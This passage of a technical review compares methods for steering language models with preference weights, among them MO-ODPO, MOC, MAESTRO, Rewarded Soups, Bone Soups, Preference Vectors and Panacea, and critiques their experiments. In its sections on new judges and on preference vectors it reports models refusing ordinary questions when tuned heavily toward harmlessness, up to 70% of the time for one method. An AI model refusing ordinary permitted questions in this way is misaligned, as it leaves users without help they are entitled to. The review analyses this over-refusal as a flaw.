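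MO-ODPO did not dominate the strongest baseline, a blend of two models, each trained with online DPO on one attribute. The blend reached the highest score on each individual attribute and had a wider front, though Gupta and colleagues judged its trade-offs between the two attributes to be worse. The abstract's claim that MO-ODPO dominates existing baselines omits this exception.

The reward models used to measure these fronts had also been used in training, so Gupta and colleagues added a second judge, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. In the dialogue test, Gemini judged which of two responses was more helpful when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, and which was more harmless when harmlessness had a weight of 0.8. A method won a prompt if it was better in one of these comparisons and at least tied in the other. Verdicts counted only if they stayed the same when the order of the responses was reversed. Over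 1,000 responses, MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15% higher than the baselines', with the smallest margin against the prompt-conditioned model trained by reinforcement learning. This is useful independent support, but Gemini judged only the attribute with the larger weight, so the test did not penalize a model for neglecting the other attribute. It also did not include balanced weights.

### How the training weights can destroy control

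MO-ODPO draws its weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random shares that add up to one. When the distribution's parameter α is 1, every split is equally likely. Smaller values make lopsided splits more likely, and larger values make even splits more likely. The table shows the size of this effect with two attributes.

| α | Chance that one attribute gets over 90% of the weight | Chance that both get between 40% and 60% |
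|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% |

Gupta and colleagues found that the wrong value of α could make the trained model lose most of its steerability. The best value was 1.0 for dialogue and 0.7 for summarisation. In dialogue, lopsided splits produced a model that could write helpful answers or harmless ones but nothing in between. In summarisation, even splits produced a model whose summaries scored about the same whatever the prompt requested.

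*Which Preferences to Train On?*, the October 2026 paper that introduced MAESTRO, reports a similar pattern with a different training algorithm (PPO) and a different model (LLaMA-2-7B). Of the three values in the table, α = 5 worked best for the harmlessness and helpfulness pair and worst for the humour and helpfulness pair, where the front collapsed at α = 5 and recovered at α = 0.5. Since the pattern appears with both algorithms, it probably depends on the attributes.

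One likely factor is how strongly the attributes conflict. On the dialogue prompts used for this comparison, scores for harmlessness and helpfulness had a rank correlation of −0.65, and scores for humour and helpfulness had one of −0.35. Suppose one user weights two attributes 60% and 40%, and another does the reverse. If the scores are standardised and normally distributed, these users disagree about which of two responses is better 26% of the time for harmlessness and helpfulness, and 18% of the time for humour and helpfulness. When the conflict is weaker, nearly even weights therefore teach a model less about what the numbers mean, and it needs to see more extreme weights. The failure in dialogue has a simpler explanation, which is that a model that seldom sees balanced weights has little opportunity to learn balanced answers.

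Gupta and colleagues conclude that a suitable distribution easily prevents collapse. *Which Preferences to Train On?* casts doubt on this. Its team rebuilt MO-ODPO on LLaMA-2-7B and tried three values of α, three learning rates and two KL penalty strengths. The front stayed collapsed, and further passes over the data barely widened it. The team attributes the collapse to its setup, because it used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, while Gupta and colleagues trained all the parameters of a larger model for longer. MO-ODPO can only learn from differences between the two responses the model writes, so a model whose responses vary little at the start may never develop a front.

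### MOC: weights that also act as targets

Multi-Objective Control (MOC) adds a training penalty when the results don't match the weights. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces it with a small game. A character spends 200 steps fishing or gathering wood, and each attempt succeeds half the time, so an episode brings in about 100 items however the character divides the time. With weights of 0.6 for wood and 0.4 for fish, gathering only wood earns a weighted-sum reward of 60, while a 60:40 split earns 52. Training on the weighted sum therefore favours doing only one activity, and in the experiment one of the two tended to dominate. A single MOC model instead brought back wood and fish in roughly the proportions the weights specified.

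With language models, MOC writes the weights $w$ in front of the prompt and trains with PPO to maximise

$$c_1\, w^\top J \;-\; c_2 \max\!\big(0,\; \mathrm{MSE}(\bar r, w) - 0.1\big)$$

Here $J$ is the list of PPO objectives, one per attribute, and $\bar r$ is the list of average scores. The first term is the usual weighted sum. The second is a penalty that applies when the mean squared difference (MSE) between the scores and the weights exceeds 0.1.

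This also makes each weight a target score for its attribute. He and colleagues rescale each attribute's scores so that an average response scores 1 and a response two standard deviations below average scores 0. Taken literally, a weight of 0 therefore sets a very low target. If a user sets humour to 1 and helpfulness to 0, the penalty pushes helpfulness down, even though the user did not ask for unhelpful jokes. The penalty helps make responses differ between settings, but it may also make some of them worse than they need to be.

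The coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ change during training. Each of the two terms has a gradient, the direction in which a small change in the parameters improves it fastest. MOC picks coefficients that add up to one and make the combined gradient as short as possible. Unless the combined gradient is zero, a small step along it improves both terms. For example, if the gradients were (2, 0) and (0, 1), the coefficients would be 0.2 and 0.8, and a step along the combined gradient, (0.4, 0.8), would improve both terms at the same rate.

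Calculating separate gradients over 7 billion parameters at every step would take too much compute. Both gradients contain a common factor, which describes how the parameters affect the model's output probabilities. MOC leaves this factor out and works directly with the policy's output probabilities, using quantities that PPO already computes. It then minimises an upper bound on the combined gradient's length instead of the length itself. With this shortcut, He and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on one A6000 graphics card, using about as much compute as ordinary RLHF.

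They tested a Llama 2 model of that size at 11 settings, using two pairs of attributes. Besides hypervolume, they report Kendall's tau, which measures whether the results are in the same order as the weights. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order.

| Method | Tau, humour and helpfulness | Tau, harmlessness and helpfulness | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness |
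|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.78 | 0.91 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| One model per setting | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Rewarded Soups | 1.00 | 0.96 | 6.1 | 8.9 |

He et al. write that MOC's tau significantly outperforms all the baselines, but only Rewards-in-Context is clearly behind. Eleven settings make 55 pairs, so a tau of 0.96 means that one pair is in the wrong order. Tau also depends only on the order of the results, not the distance between them, so a model whose answers hardly change can still score 1. The hypervolumes show a larger advantage, especially with humour. However, a dedicated model, trained for one setting, should do at least as well at that setting as a shared model if both are fully trained. A hypervolume less than half of MOC's suggests that the dedicated models were not. They also covered only five of the 11 settings, which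 lowers their hypervolume a little.

He and colleagues then gave the model four groups of random weights not seen in training. MOC kept them in perfect order for both pairs of attributes, while Rewards-in-Context had taus between 0.6 and 1. MOC's hypervolume was also higher in every group, although in one case by only 2%. This was a fairly easy test of generalisation, because the training weights ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and no new weight could be more than 0.05 from one of them. The paper describes the task as interpolation.

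With harmlessness, helpfulness and humour together, MOC's hypervolume was 50.3, against 27.6 for Rewards-in-Context. The tau between each attribute's weight and its score was 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humour and 0.51 for helpfulness. These figures aren't directly comparable with the taus for two attributes, because an attribute's score now also depends on how the remaining weight is split between the other two. Still, a user can be less sure that raising the weight on helpfulness will make the answer more helpful.

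To find out what the penalty contributes, He and colleagues removed it and trained a Qwen2.5-7B model on the weighted sum alone. Tau fell from 0.96 to 0.56, as the number of pairs in the wrong order rose from 1 to 12 out of 55, and hypervolume fell from 10.9 to 6.3. This result is unfavourable to DPA and MO-ODPO, which both rely on the weighted sum. MAESTRO also relies on it but did not need a penalty.

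### MAESTRO: training on the weights that do worst

MAESTRO's prompts state the weights as percentages, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." A short description of each attribute follows, with an instruction to favour the attribute that has more weight when they conflict. The model trains with PPO on the weighted-sum reward, and an adversary keeps changing the distribution of training weights:

$$\max_\theta \min_\alpha \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[w^\top r(x,y)\big]$$

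Here $\alpha$ has a separate entry for each attribute, so the distribution can favor one attribute as well as even or lopsided splits. The model is trained to raise the average reward, while the adversary searches for a distribution that lowers it.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* justifies this by proving that a model can have a good average reward while doing poorly on some preference weights. Suppose that 10% of the training weights are hard to satisfy, and that a change to the model lowers the reward by one point for those weights and raises it by one point for the rest. The average rises by 0.8 points, so training on a fixed distribution would make the change. An adversary would respond by drawing more of the hard weights.

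Each round has two parts. First, the model answers eight prompts with weights drawn from the current distribution. Each answer gets a relative score on each attribute, based on how it compares with the other seven, so that an attribute with large raw scores can't dominate. The adversary then adjusts the distribution with

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta g_i}$$

where $g_i$ estimates how much the average score would rise if $\alpha_i$ were larger, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In the second part, the model answers 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution and PPO updates it. The adversary chooses a whole distribution because the single worst set of weights could jump around from one round to the next.

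A low reward is sometimes the best the model can achieve. When two attributes conflict, the highest possible reward may be much lower for even weights than for weights that put everything on one attribute. The adversary then tends to choose even weights, even if the model already handles them as well as it can. Avoiding this would require knowing the best achievable reward for each set of weights, which can't be found without the dedicated models that MAESTRO is meant to replace. The paper acknowledges that its update is a heuristic and relies on experiments to justify it.

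The experiments used LLaMA-2-7B with 11 settings for each pair of attributes. The table gives the average hypervolume over five training runs, and the resources used to train for harmlessness and helpfulness. Bone Soups is a variant of Rewarded Soups. Panacea feeds the weights into added parameters instead of the prompt.

| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness | GPU hours |
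|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 20.12 |

MAESTRO leads clearly on the two dialogue pairs. On summaries, its lead over Bone Soups is much smaller than the variation between runs. At the worst-served setting in dialogue, MAESTRO's reward is 0.76 for the pair with harmlessness, compared with 0.41 for the best baseline, and 1.08 for the pair with humour, compared with 0.67. *Which Preferences to Train On?* also plots the fronts for all three dialogue attributes together at 13 settings, and MAESTRO's front covers a wider region than those of Rewards-in-Context and the blended models.

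Training a separate model for each of the 11 settings took 101.94 GPU hours, or about 9.3 hours per model. MAESTRO took 8.95 hours, close to the time for one of those models, and saves time because it needs only one model. In the plots, its front matched or exceeded that of the separate models.

Compared with the best fixed distribution, the adversary improved the front modestly for harmlessness and helpfulness and much more for humour and helpfulness. A developer with time to tune α would gain less from the adversary, but it makes the tuning unnecessary and can shift the distribution as the model improves.

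Neither method can create a trade-off where the attributes hardly conflict. In another summarisation test, the two reward models ranked responses almost independently. MAESTRO produced nearly identical summaries at every setting, and even separately trained models differed only slightly. A collapsed front can therefore mean either that training has failed or that the attributes hardly conflict.

MAESTRO succeeded without MOC's penalty, which is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' experiment. The adversary may be one reason for the difference. Another may be that MAESTRO's prompts include written descriptions, while MOC's contain only reward labels and numbers. Removing the descriptions from MAESTRO's prompts made the front narrower at its ends. The base models also differed. Neither paper tested the other's method, so we don't know which of these matters most.

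### New attributes and new judges

A MAESTRO user can name an attribute that the model was never trained on. *Which Preferences to Train On?* took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and prompted it for humour and helpfulness, then did the reverse with another model. Both models covered most of the Pareto front of a model trained on the requested pair. The same prompts moved the answers of the model from before preference training only a fifth to a quarter as far.

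The paper concludes that MAESTRO learns to follow stated preferences in general. The experiment only partly supports this, because both attribute pairs include helpfulness. A model that had learned what "20% helpful" means could respond to that number and ignore the word "humorous". Doing so would still raise its humour score, because the classifier that assigns the score favours brief, casual replies over long explanations. Two pairs with no attribute in common would be a stronger test.

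In the other check, the team rescored every method's existing responses for harmlessness and helpfulness, using reward models that weren't used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead on both dialogue datasets, while the front of Rewards-in-Context fell well inside the fronts of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. *Which Preferences to Train On?* suggests that Rewards-in-Context learns to reproduce the scores of particular reward models and so depends on them more than other methods do. This is plausible, but MAESTRO also trained on those reward models, and the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

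The new judges also exposed a fault in every method on one of the datasets. When harmlessness had most of the weight, models refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The new reward model gave these refusals low scores, but the original had given them high scores. A plot of the original scores would therefore show the harmlessness weight working as intended, even though a user would find the model useless for ordinary questions. The problem did not appear on the other dataset, BeaverTails, where most prompts are harmful and a model ought to refuse them.

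### Can language models read the numbers?

All the methods so far depend on a language model responding sensibly to numerals. In *UC-MOA*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a weakness, because language models often struggle to judge fine differences between quantities. They criticise Rewards-in-Context, where a model asked for particular scores on helpfulness and humour has to work out which responses come closest to both numbers. If it interprets the numbers only roughly, it may produce answers that suit a different user.

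Utility-Conditioned Multi-Objective Alignment (UC-MOA) replaces the scores with a label. It starts from a library of utility functions, each of which turns a list of attribute scores into one number and represents a different kind of user. The functions are small neural networks in which a higher score on any attribute always raises the result, and they are trained to be as different as possible. They need not be weighted sums, so a function can, for example, follow the lower of two scores and favour balanced answers that weighted sums miss.

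Cheng and colleagues then find the function that ranks each existing response highest, comparing percentiles instead of raw values. If a response is in the top 5% according to function 3 and only in the top 30% according to the others, its prompt gets the label for function 3. They train the language model to reproduce each response from its labelled prompt, and further rounds use responses that the model has written itself. The number in the label only identifies the function, so function 4 need not resemble function 3, and the model never has to compare quantities.

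At inference time, a user can give weights, which the system converts into target scores. It then selects the label of the function that assigns those scores the highest value. Because this step compares raw values, it could too often select a function that assigns high values to everything. Alternatively, the user can rate a few sample responses, and the system selects the function whose values are closest to those ratings. Rating responses is easier for people who can't express their preferences as weights, but both methods limit users to the functions in the library.

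In tests on LLaMA-2-7B, UC-MOA's fronts lay outside those of Rewards-in-Context, Rewarded Soups and separately trained models. UC-MOA took 11.3 GPU hours on the dialogue task, compared with 20.3 for Rewards-in-Context. Cheng and colleagues checked whether the model follows its labels by giving it the label for function 9 in a test with harmlessness and humour. After normalisation, the responses scored higher on function 9 than on any other function, though this tests only one label. Cheng and colleagues also prove that the model's trade-offs are optimal, but the proof assumes that each label already produces the best possible responses for its function.

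Cheng and colleagues ran a user study, which is rare in this literature, where most evaluations use reward models. Twelve volunteers each compared two answers to each of five prompts, one from UC-MOA and one from Rewards-in-Context, without knowing which was which. They chose UC-MOA's answer in 46 of 60 votes, or 77%. The researchers report that a majority this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

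That calculation treats the 60 votes as independent, although they concern only five pairs of answers. If all the volunteers had agreed about every pair, a four-to-one split across the pairs would have produced 48 votes, and a split at least that lopsided occurs by chance 38% of the time. The volunteers also chose the answer that was better on humour and helpfulness together. The study therefore measured overall quality on these prompts, and did not test whether users with different preferences each got what they wanted.

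These results don't show that numerals caused the problems of Rewards-in-Context, because UC-MOA also changed the utility functions and how responses are matched to requests. A cleaner experiment would train two models on the same responses and preferences, one with numerals in its prompts and the other with labels.

Applying the objection to DPA extends Cheng and colleagues' argument, because DPA's numbers are weights, not target scores. A model doesn't have to interpret weights as precisely, because a small error usually reduces the user's reward only slightly.

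MAESTRO's results suggest that models can read weights well enough for some purposes. LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023, learned to trace a front from percentages in steps of ten, and it did better against its rivals on the dataset with longer prompts, where the percentages made up a smaller part of the text. *Which Preferences to Train On?* credits this to training the model against the reward. MOC's perfect ordering at unfamiliar weights also counts against the objection. However, a step of ten percentage points turns the preference direction by 6 to 11 degrees, while DPA's prompt format allows steps of about half a degree. Neither MAESTRO nor MOC tested whether a model can follow changes that small.

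## Adding preferences in the model's parameters

A system can also apply a user's preference weights to the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model then has no numerals to interpret, because each user gets a slightly different model. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed a simple way to build one. A developer fine-tunes one copy of a starting model for each attribute, then averages the copies' parameters using the user's weights:

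$$\theta(\lambda) = \lambda_1\theta_1 + \dots + \lambda_k\theta_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k = 1$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the full list of parameters of the model trained on attribute $i$. If a parameter is 0.30 in the helpfulness model and 0.50 in the brevity model, its value is 0.35 in the averaged model for a user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The averaging requires no further training, so it can happen after the user states a preference.

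The main alternative was to train a separate model on the weighted-sum reward for every set of weights. With weights in steps of 0.1, that takes 11 models for two attributes, 66 for three and 286 for four, while Rewarded Soups needs only one model per attribute. *Personalized Soups*, published the same year (2023), also merges single-attribute models on request, and stresses that the training it requires grows linearly with the number of preferences instead of exponentially. For example, ten yes-or-no preferences have 1,024 combinations but only 20 separate options to train for.

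### What averaging assumes

A network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters, so averaging the parameters of two good networks may produce a useless one. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of $x$ by adding two units, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$. A second network can have the same units in the opposite order. Their input parameters are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which average to (0, 0), so the averaged network returns 0 for every input.

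Networks trained separately from scratch can differ in this way, and Rame and colleagues note that the assumption behind their method fails for them. Reordering the units to match has had only moderate success. Copies of one pre-trained model, however, start with every unit in the same role, and fine-tuning usually changes the parameters too little to disturb this. The assumption, called linear mode connectivity, is that for every attribute $j$

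$$R_j\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_j(\theta_i)$$

where $R_j(\theta)$ is the average score on attribute $j$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. If the helpfulness model scores 80 for helpfulness and the brevity model scores 40, an equal blend must score at least 60. A system that tossed a coin to decide which of the two models should answer would average exactly 60, so the condition says that blending is no worse than choosing at random.

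Rame and colleagues also make the stronger assumption that the blends lie on the Pareto front. They prove that both assumptions approximately hold if the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters and curve along the same axes. This simplification is reasonable only while the fine-tuned models stay close together, and long training on conflicting attributes might drive them apart.

Rame and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to summarise news, once with a reward for completeness and once with a reward for factual accuracy. Blends of the two models scored above the straight line between the two models' scores. They also came close to the front of models trained separately for each set of weights. The area between the front and an ideal point, where smaller is better, was 0.367 for the blends and 0.340 for the separate models. On Reddit posts the blends did slightly better than the separate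 models, with an area of 1.176 against 1.186.

Summarisation may be an easy case, since a summary can be both complete and accurate. Another experiment averaged four assistant models, but their reward models all scored answers for adequacy, so it provides little evidence about conflicting attributes.

### Bone Soups: mixing the rewards before the models

Averaging can satisfy the first assumption and still miss the best trade-off. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, illustrate this with a model that has only two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and two rewards:

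$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2$$

The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). For a user with equal weights, the best point is (2, −0.6), where the weighted-sum reward is −2.6. Averaging the two specialised models gives (2, 0), where the weighted-sum reward is −3.5. The average is worse because it does not account for the second reward being four times as sensitive to $y$ as the first, which puts the best $y$ closer to −1 than to 1.

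The blend at (2, 0) satisfies linear mode connectivity, since its rewards of −2 and −5 are better than the specialised models' averages of −4 and −10. But the point (1.6, −0.26) is better on both rewards, so the blend isn't on the Pareto front. These rewards are quadratic and curve along the same axes, as in Rame and colleagues' proof, so "approximately" can allow a noticeable loss.

Xie and colleagues therefore train each component model on a mixture of the rewards. In the example, mixtures of 60:40 and 40:60 produce models at (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Their average is (2, −0.58), and its weighted-sum reward is within 0.001 of the best possible.

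The user's weights then need converting, because the component models already represent compromises. Write $w_i$ for the list of reward weights used to train component $i$. Bone Soups chooses coefficients $\lambda_i$ that reproduce the user's weights $\mu$:

$$\mu = \lambda_1 w_1 + \dots + \lambda_k w_k$$

If two components are trained at 70:30 and 30:70, a user who wants 70:30 gets the first component. A user who cares only about the first attribute gets 1.75 times the first component minus 0.75 times the second. This extrapolates beyond both models, so Bone Soups makes results somewhat less certain at the extremes in order to improve them for intermediate preferences. More even mixtures would make the components too similar to provide much control. Xie and colleagues chose the larger share from 60%, 70% and 80% by training each version for a fifth of the usual steps and comparing the results.

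The table gives hypervolumes (higher is better) for their experiments with Llama 2 7B. It includes Rewards-in-Context, which puts target scores in the prompt, for comparison.

| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Helpfulness and humour | Summary faithfulness and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Soups | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| Rewarded Soups | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.61 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.45 | 0.66 | 1.23 |

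Rewards-in-Context had the highest hypervolume on summaries, but only 6 of its 11 settings produced points on its front, and its results followed the order of the weights less reliably. Bone Soups beat Rewarded Soups on all three pairs, and MAESTRO's developers later found the same ranking in their own tests. Part of this advantage may come from a separate step in Bone Soups that moves each blend 10 to 50% further from the starting model. Xie and colleagues used reward models and GPT-4 as judges and acknowledge that they ran no human evaluation.

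### Preference Vectors: adding differences between opposed models

When weights must add up to one, a user can get more of one attribute only by accepting less of another. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, remove this restriction by adding changes to a model instead of averaging models. They build on task arithmetic, an earlier technique that subtracts a model's original parameters from its fine-tuned ones to isolate what it learned. Their method has three stages:

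1. Start from one instruction-tuned model and train four copies with DPO. One learns from pairs labelled for helpfulness and another from the same pairs with the labels swapped, so that it learns to give the less helpful answer. The other two do the same for harmlessness.
2. Subtract the parameters of each reversed model from those of its normal counterpart. The two differences are the preference vectors.
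3. Multiply each preference vector by a strength that the user chooses, and add the results to the starting model.

In symbols,

$$\phi_{\text{help}} = \theta_{\text{help}+} - \theta_{\text{help}-}, \qquad \phi_{\text{harm}} = \theta_{\text{harmless}+} - \theta_{\text{harmless}-}$$

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{harm}}\,\phi_{\text{harm}}$$

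where $\phi_{\text{harm}}$ points towards harmlessness. An example with two parameters shows how this works. The starting model is at (1, 1), and the rest of the numbers are invented.

| Attribute | Normal labels | Reversed labels | Preference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | (1.5, 1.2) | (0.6, 1.2) | (0.9, 0) |
| Harmlessness | (1.3, 1.3) | (1.0, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.7) |

Both helpfulness models raised the second parameter by 0.2, perhaps because they trained on the same kind of text. Subtracting one model from the other removes this shared change and keeps what distinguishes helpful answers from unhelpful ones. With both strengths at 1, the combined model's parameters are (2.2, 1.7). Halving only the strength of harmlessness gives (2.05, 1.35). The first parameter changes too because both the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors affect it.

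In the real models, the normal and reversed versions moved in broadly opposite directions from the starting point, with cosine similarities of −0.47 to −0.71. Exact opposites would score −1, so the reversed models add information. On the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1, using both versions gave a helpfulness score of 2.00 and a harmlessness score of 3.25, compared with 1.45 and 1.27 using only the normal versions.

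However, subtraction also makes the vectors longer. If the normal and reversed changes are of similar size, then given those cosines, their difference is 1.7 to 1.85 times as long as the normal change alone. A larger step in the same direction might have achieved some of the improvement. A fairer comparison would scale both sets of vectors to the same length.

#### Changing the strengths

Liang and colleagues tested strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 for each attribute. Helpfulness and harmlessness changed smoothly with the strengths, rising with positive values and falling with negative ones. A user could therefore ask for shorter answers, as in DPA, by giving a verbosity vector a negative strength. A negative strength on the harmlessness vector makes the model more harmful, so an operator would have to limit the allowed range.

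Scores peaked at a strength near 1, the default, and a finer test between 0.5 and 1.5 showed mild trade-offs between the attributes. The helpfulness and harmlessness vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.34 to 0.40, and Liang and colleagues suggest that this partial agreement kept the trade-offs small. Other pairs of attributes may be less compatible.

The next table compares the method with Rewarded Soups on LLaMA 3.1. The last column gives the average refusal score that GPT-4o assigned on ordinary factual questions.

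| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusal of ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vectors from DPO | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10% |
| Preference vectors from PPO | 2.47 | 5.93 | 70% |
| Rewarded Soups from PPO | 1.81 | 5.57 | 19% |

Liang and colleagues describe their method's harmlessness as comparable to that of the other methods, but the DPO version scores well below Rewarded Soups on this measure. The PPO version reaches a similar score only by refusing most ordinary questions. Much of the difference between the methods therefore seems to come from the training algorithm, not the arithmetic. The same is true of training time, which was 4 hours for the DPO vectors and 31 hours for Rewarded Soups. With DPO, Rewarded Soups would need only two models instead of four.

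DPO also made the vectors more reproducible. Vectors from different random seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with DPO, against 0.26 for helpfulness and 0.21 for harmlessness with PPO. Repeating the PPO training may therefore produce vectors that point in quite different directions.

Student volunteers ranked answers from four methods without knowing which was which. They used ten sets of questions, each with five questions per attribute. The DPO vectors had a win rate of 78% for helpfulness, the highest of the four, and 52% for harmlessness, behind Rewarded Soups at 59%. The study supports the scores for the default strengths, but it didn't test whether changing the strengths gives different users what they ask for.

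#### Adding more preferences

A developer can add an attribute by training another pair of models, without changing the existing vectors. Liang and colleagues did this with a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2, adding psychological counselling (supportive, emotionally aware answers) and honesty (answers that state the limits of the model's knowledge). Each column below has its own scale, so scores are comparable only within a column.

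| Vectors added | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Counselling | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| The same two and counselling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| The same two and honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

Each new vector had its intended effect, and with all four added, the model still scored higher than the starting model on every attribute. But the counselling vector lowered honesty below its starting level when the honesty vector was absent. The honesty vector unexpectedly raised helpfulness from 1.39 to 2.27, but this gain disappeared when the counselling vector was also added. A measure of interference between the vectors rose from 0.41 with two vectors to 2.33 with four.

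Even if a developer trains the vectors separately, their effects may interact when combined. The developer would need to test them together, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each added vector. All the scores in the table are for strengths of 1, so the experiment also doesn't show how well a user could adjust four attributes at once.

### Panacea and CLP: training the blends

Rewarded Soups and Preference Vectors train models at the extremes and use arithmetic to produce the models in between. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) also trains on the intermediate preference weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's original parameter matrices fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices to each. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 update has 65,536 numbers, while the full matrix has almost 17 million.

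Panacea writes the update as a sum of simple pieces, each made from one column $u$ and one row $v^\top$:

$$W(\lambda) = W_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{8} \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^\top + \sum_{i=1}^{k} s\,\lambda_i\, u_{8+i}\, v_{8+i}^\top$$

The first eight pieces are the same for every user. Each attribute has one further piece, and its size is the user's weight $\lambda_i$ times a factor $s$ that the model learns separately for each matrix. The multipliers $\sigma_j$ and $s\lambda_i$ are the update's singular values. Doubling the weight on an attribute doubles its piece everywhere in the network. The pieces are still added together, but every training batch uses a new random set of preference weights, so the pieces are trained to work in combination.

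The learned factor matters because the shared multipliers were usually between 0.01 and 0.00001, so an unscaled weight of 0.5 would dominate them. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the learned factors with one fixed value, the front was clearly worse for every value they tried from 1 down to 0.00001.

With reinforcement learning on helpfulness and harmlessness, Panacea's hypervolume was 77% higher than that of Rewarded Soups on one Llama model and 62% higher on another. With DPO, it was only 1% and 6% higher. With conciseness added and reinforcement learning used again, most of the Rewarded Soups results bunched in a corner of the plot, while Panacea's spread out evenly. This would be expected if intermediate blends perform worse because they were never trained.

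Panacea also handled ten attributes, such as humour, formality and creativity, with a hypervolume of 0.12 against 0.01. This test measured how well the model predicted example responses in each style, and nobody rated the responses it wrote. Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the whole Pareto front, but the proof assumes that it can reach the highest weighted-sum reward for every set of weights, which is most of what a user would want proved. In MAESTRO's later comparison, Panacea had a lower hypervolume than Rewarded Soups on all three pairs of attributes, so its advantage may depend on the training set-up.

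Conditional Language Policy (CLP; Kaiwen Wang, Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) also trains one steerable model. It keeps several versions of selected parameters, mixes them according to the user's weights and uses the same remaining parameters for all users. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this design and compares it with putting the setting in the prompt.

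The setting was a risk level instead of a list of attribute weights. At a level of 0.2, for example, training raises the average reward of the worst fifth of the model's responses. A small added network converts the level into mixing coefficients. The model was trained at five levels and also tested at the four levels in between. On all three tasks, changing the parameters gave better overall results than changing the prompt. Mixing parameters in the attention layers, which relate words to one another, was only slightly better than mixing them in the final layer, although earlier work on attribute weights had found a larger advantage.

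This is evidence against putting weights in the prompt, but the main comparison used a model with only 70 million parameters, which may be especially bad at interpreting such numbers. MAESTRO's results with a model a hundred times as large suggest that not every model has this difficulty. The attention version added only about 1% to the model's parameters and took the same time to train as the prompt version.

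### Costs compared with prompt weights

| | Rewarded Soups | Preference Vectors | Panacea | DPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models to train for $k$ attributes | $k$ | $2k$ | 1 | 1, in several rounds |
| Stored besides the starting model | $k$ models or adapters | $k$ vectors | 1 adapter | 1 fine-tuned model |
| Change for new preference weights | Add up parameters | Add up parameters | Rescale the attribute pieces | Edit the prompt |
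| Training on intermediate weights | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training for a new attribute | 1 more model | 2 more models | Train again | Train again |

DPA's developers objected that Rewarded Soups requires an operator to store several language models. This is a serious problem if each one is a full copy. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, so storing one for each of ten attributes would take 140 gigabytes. But Zhong and colleagues note that a rank-8 adapter for a model of this size has nearly 20 million parameters, or about 40 megabytes. Ten adapters would take 0.4 gigabytes, less than 3% of the space for one full model.

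The storage objection was weak from the start because Rame and colleagues had used low-rank adapters in their LLaMA experiments before DPA appeared. It is stronger for preference vectors from full fine-tuning, each of which is as large as the model. The developer can discard the four trained models after subtracting, but still has to keep two vectors.

Adapters need some care when blending. An adapter's effect is the product of its two matrices, $BA$, and averaging the matrices separately isn't the same as averaging the products. With single numbers in place of matrices, $B = A = 2$ and $B = A = -2$ both give a product of 4. The average product is 4, but the product of the averages is 0. A system can avoid this by keeping the adapters separate and adding their effects:

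$$W(\lambda)\,x = W_0x + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(A_i x)$$

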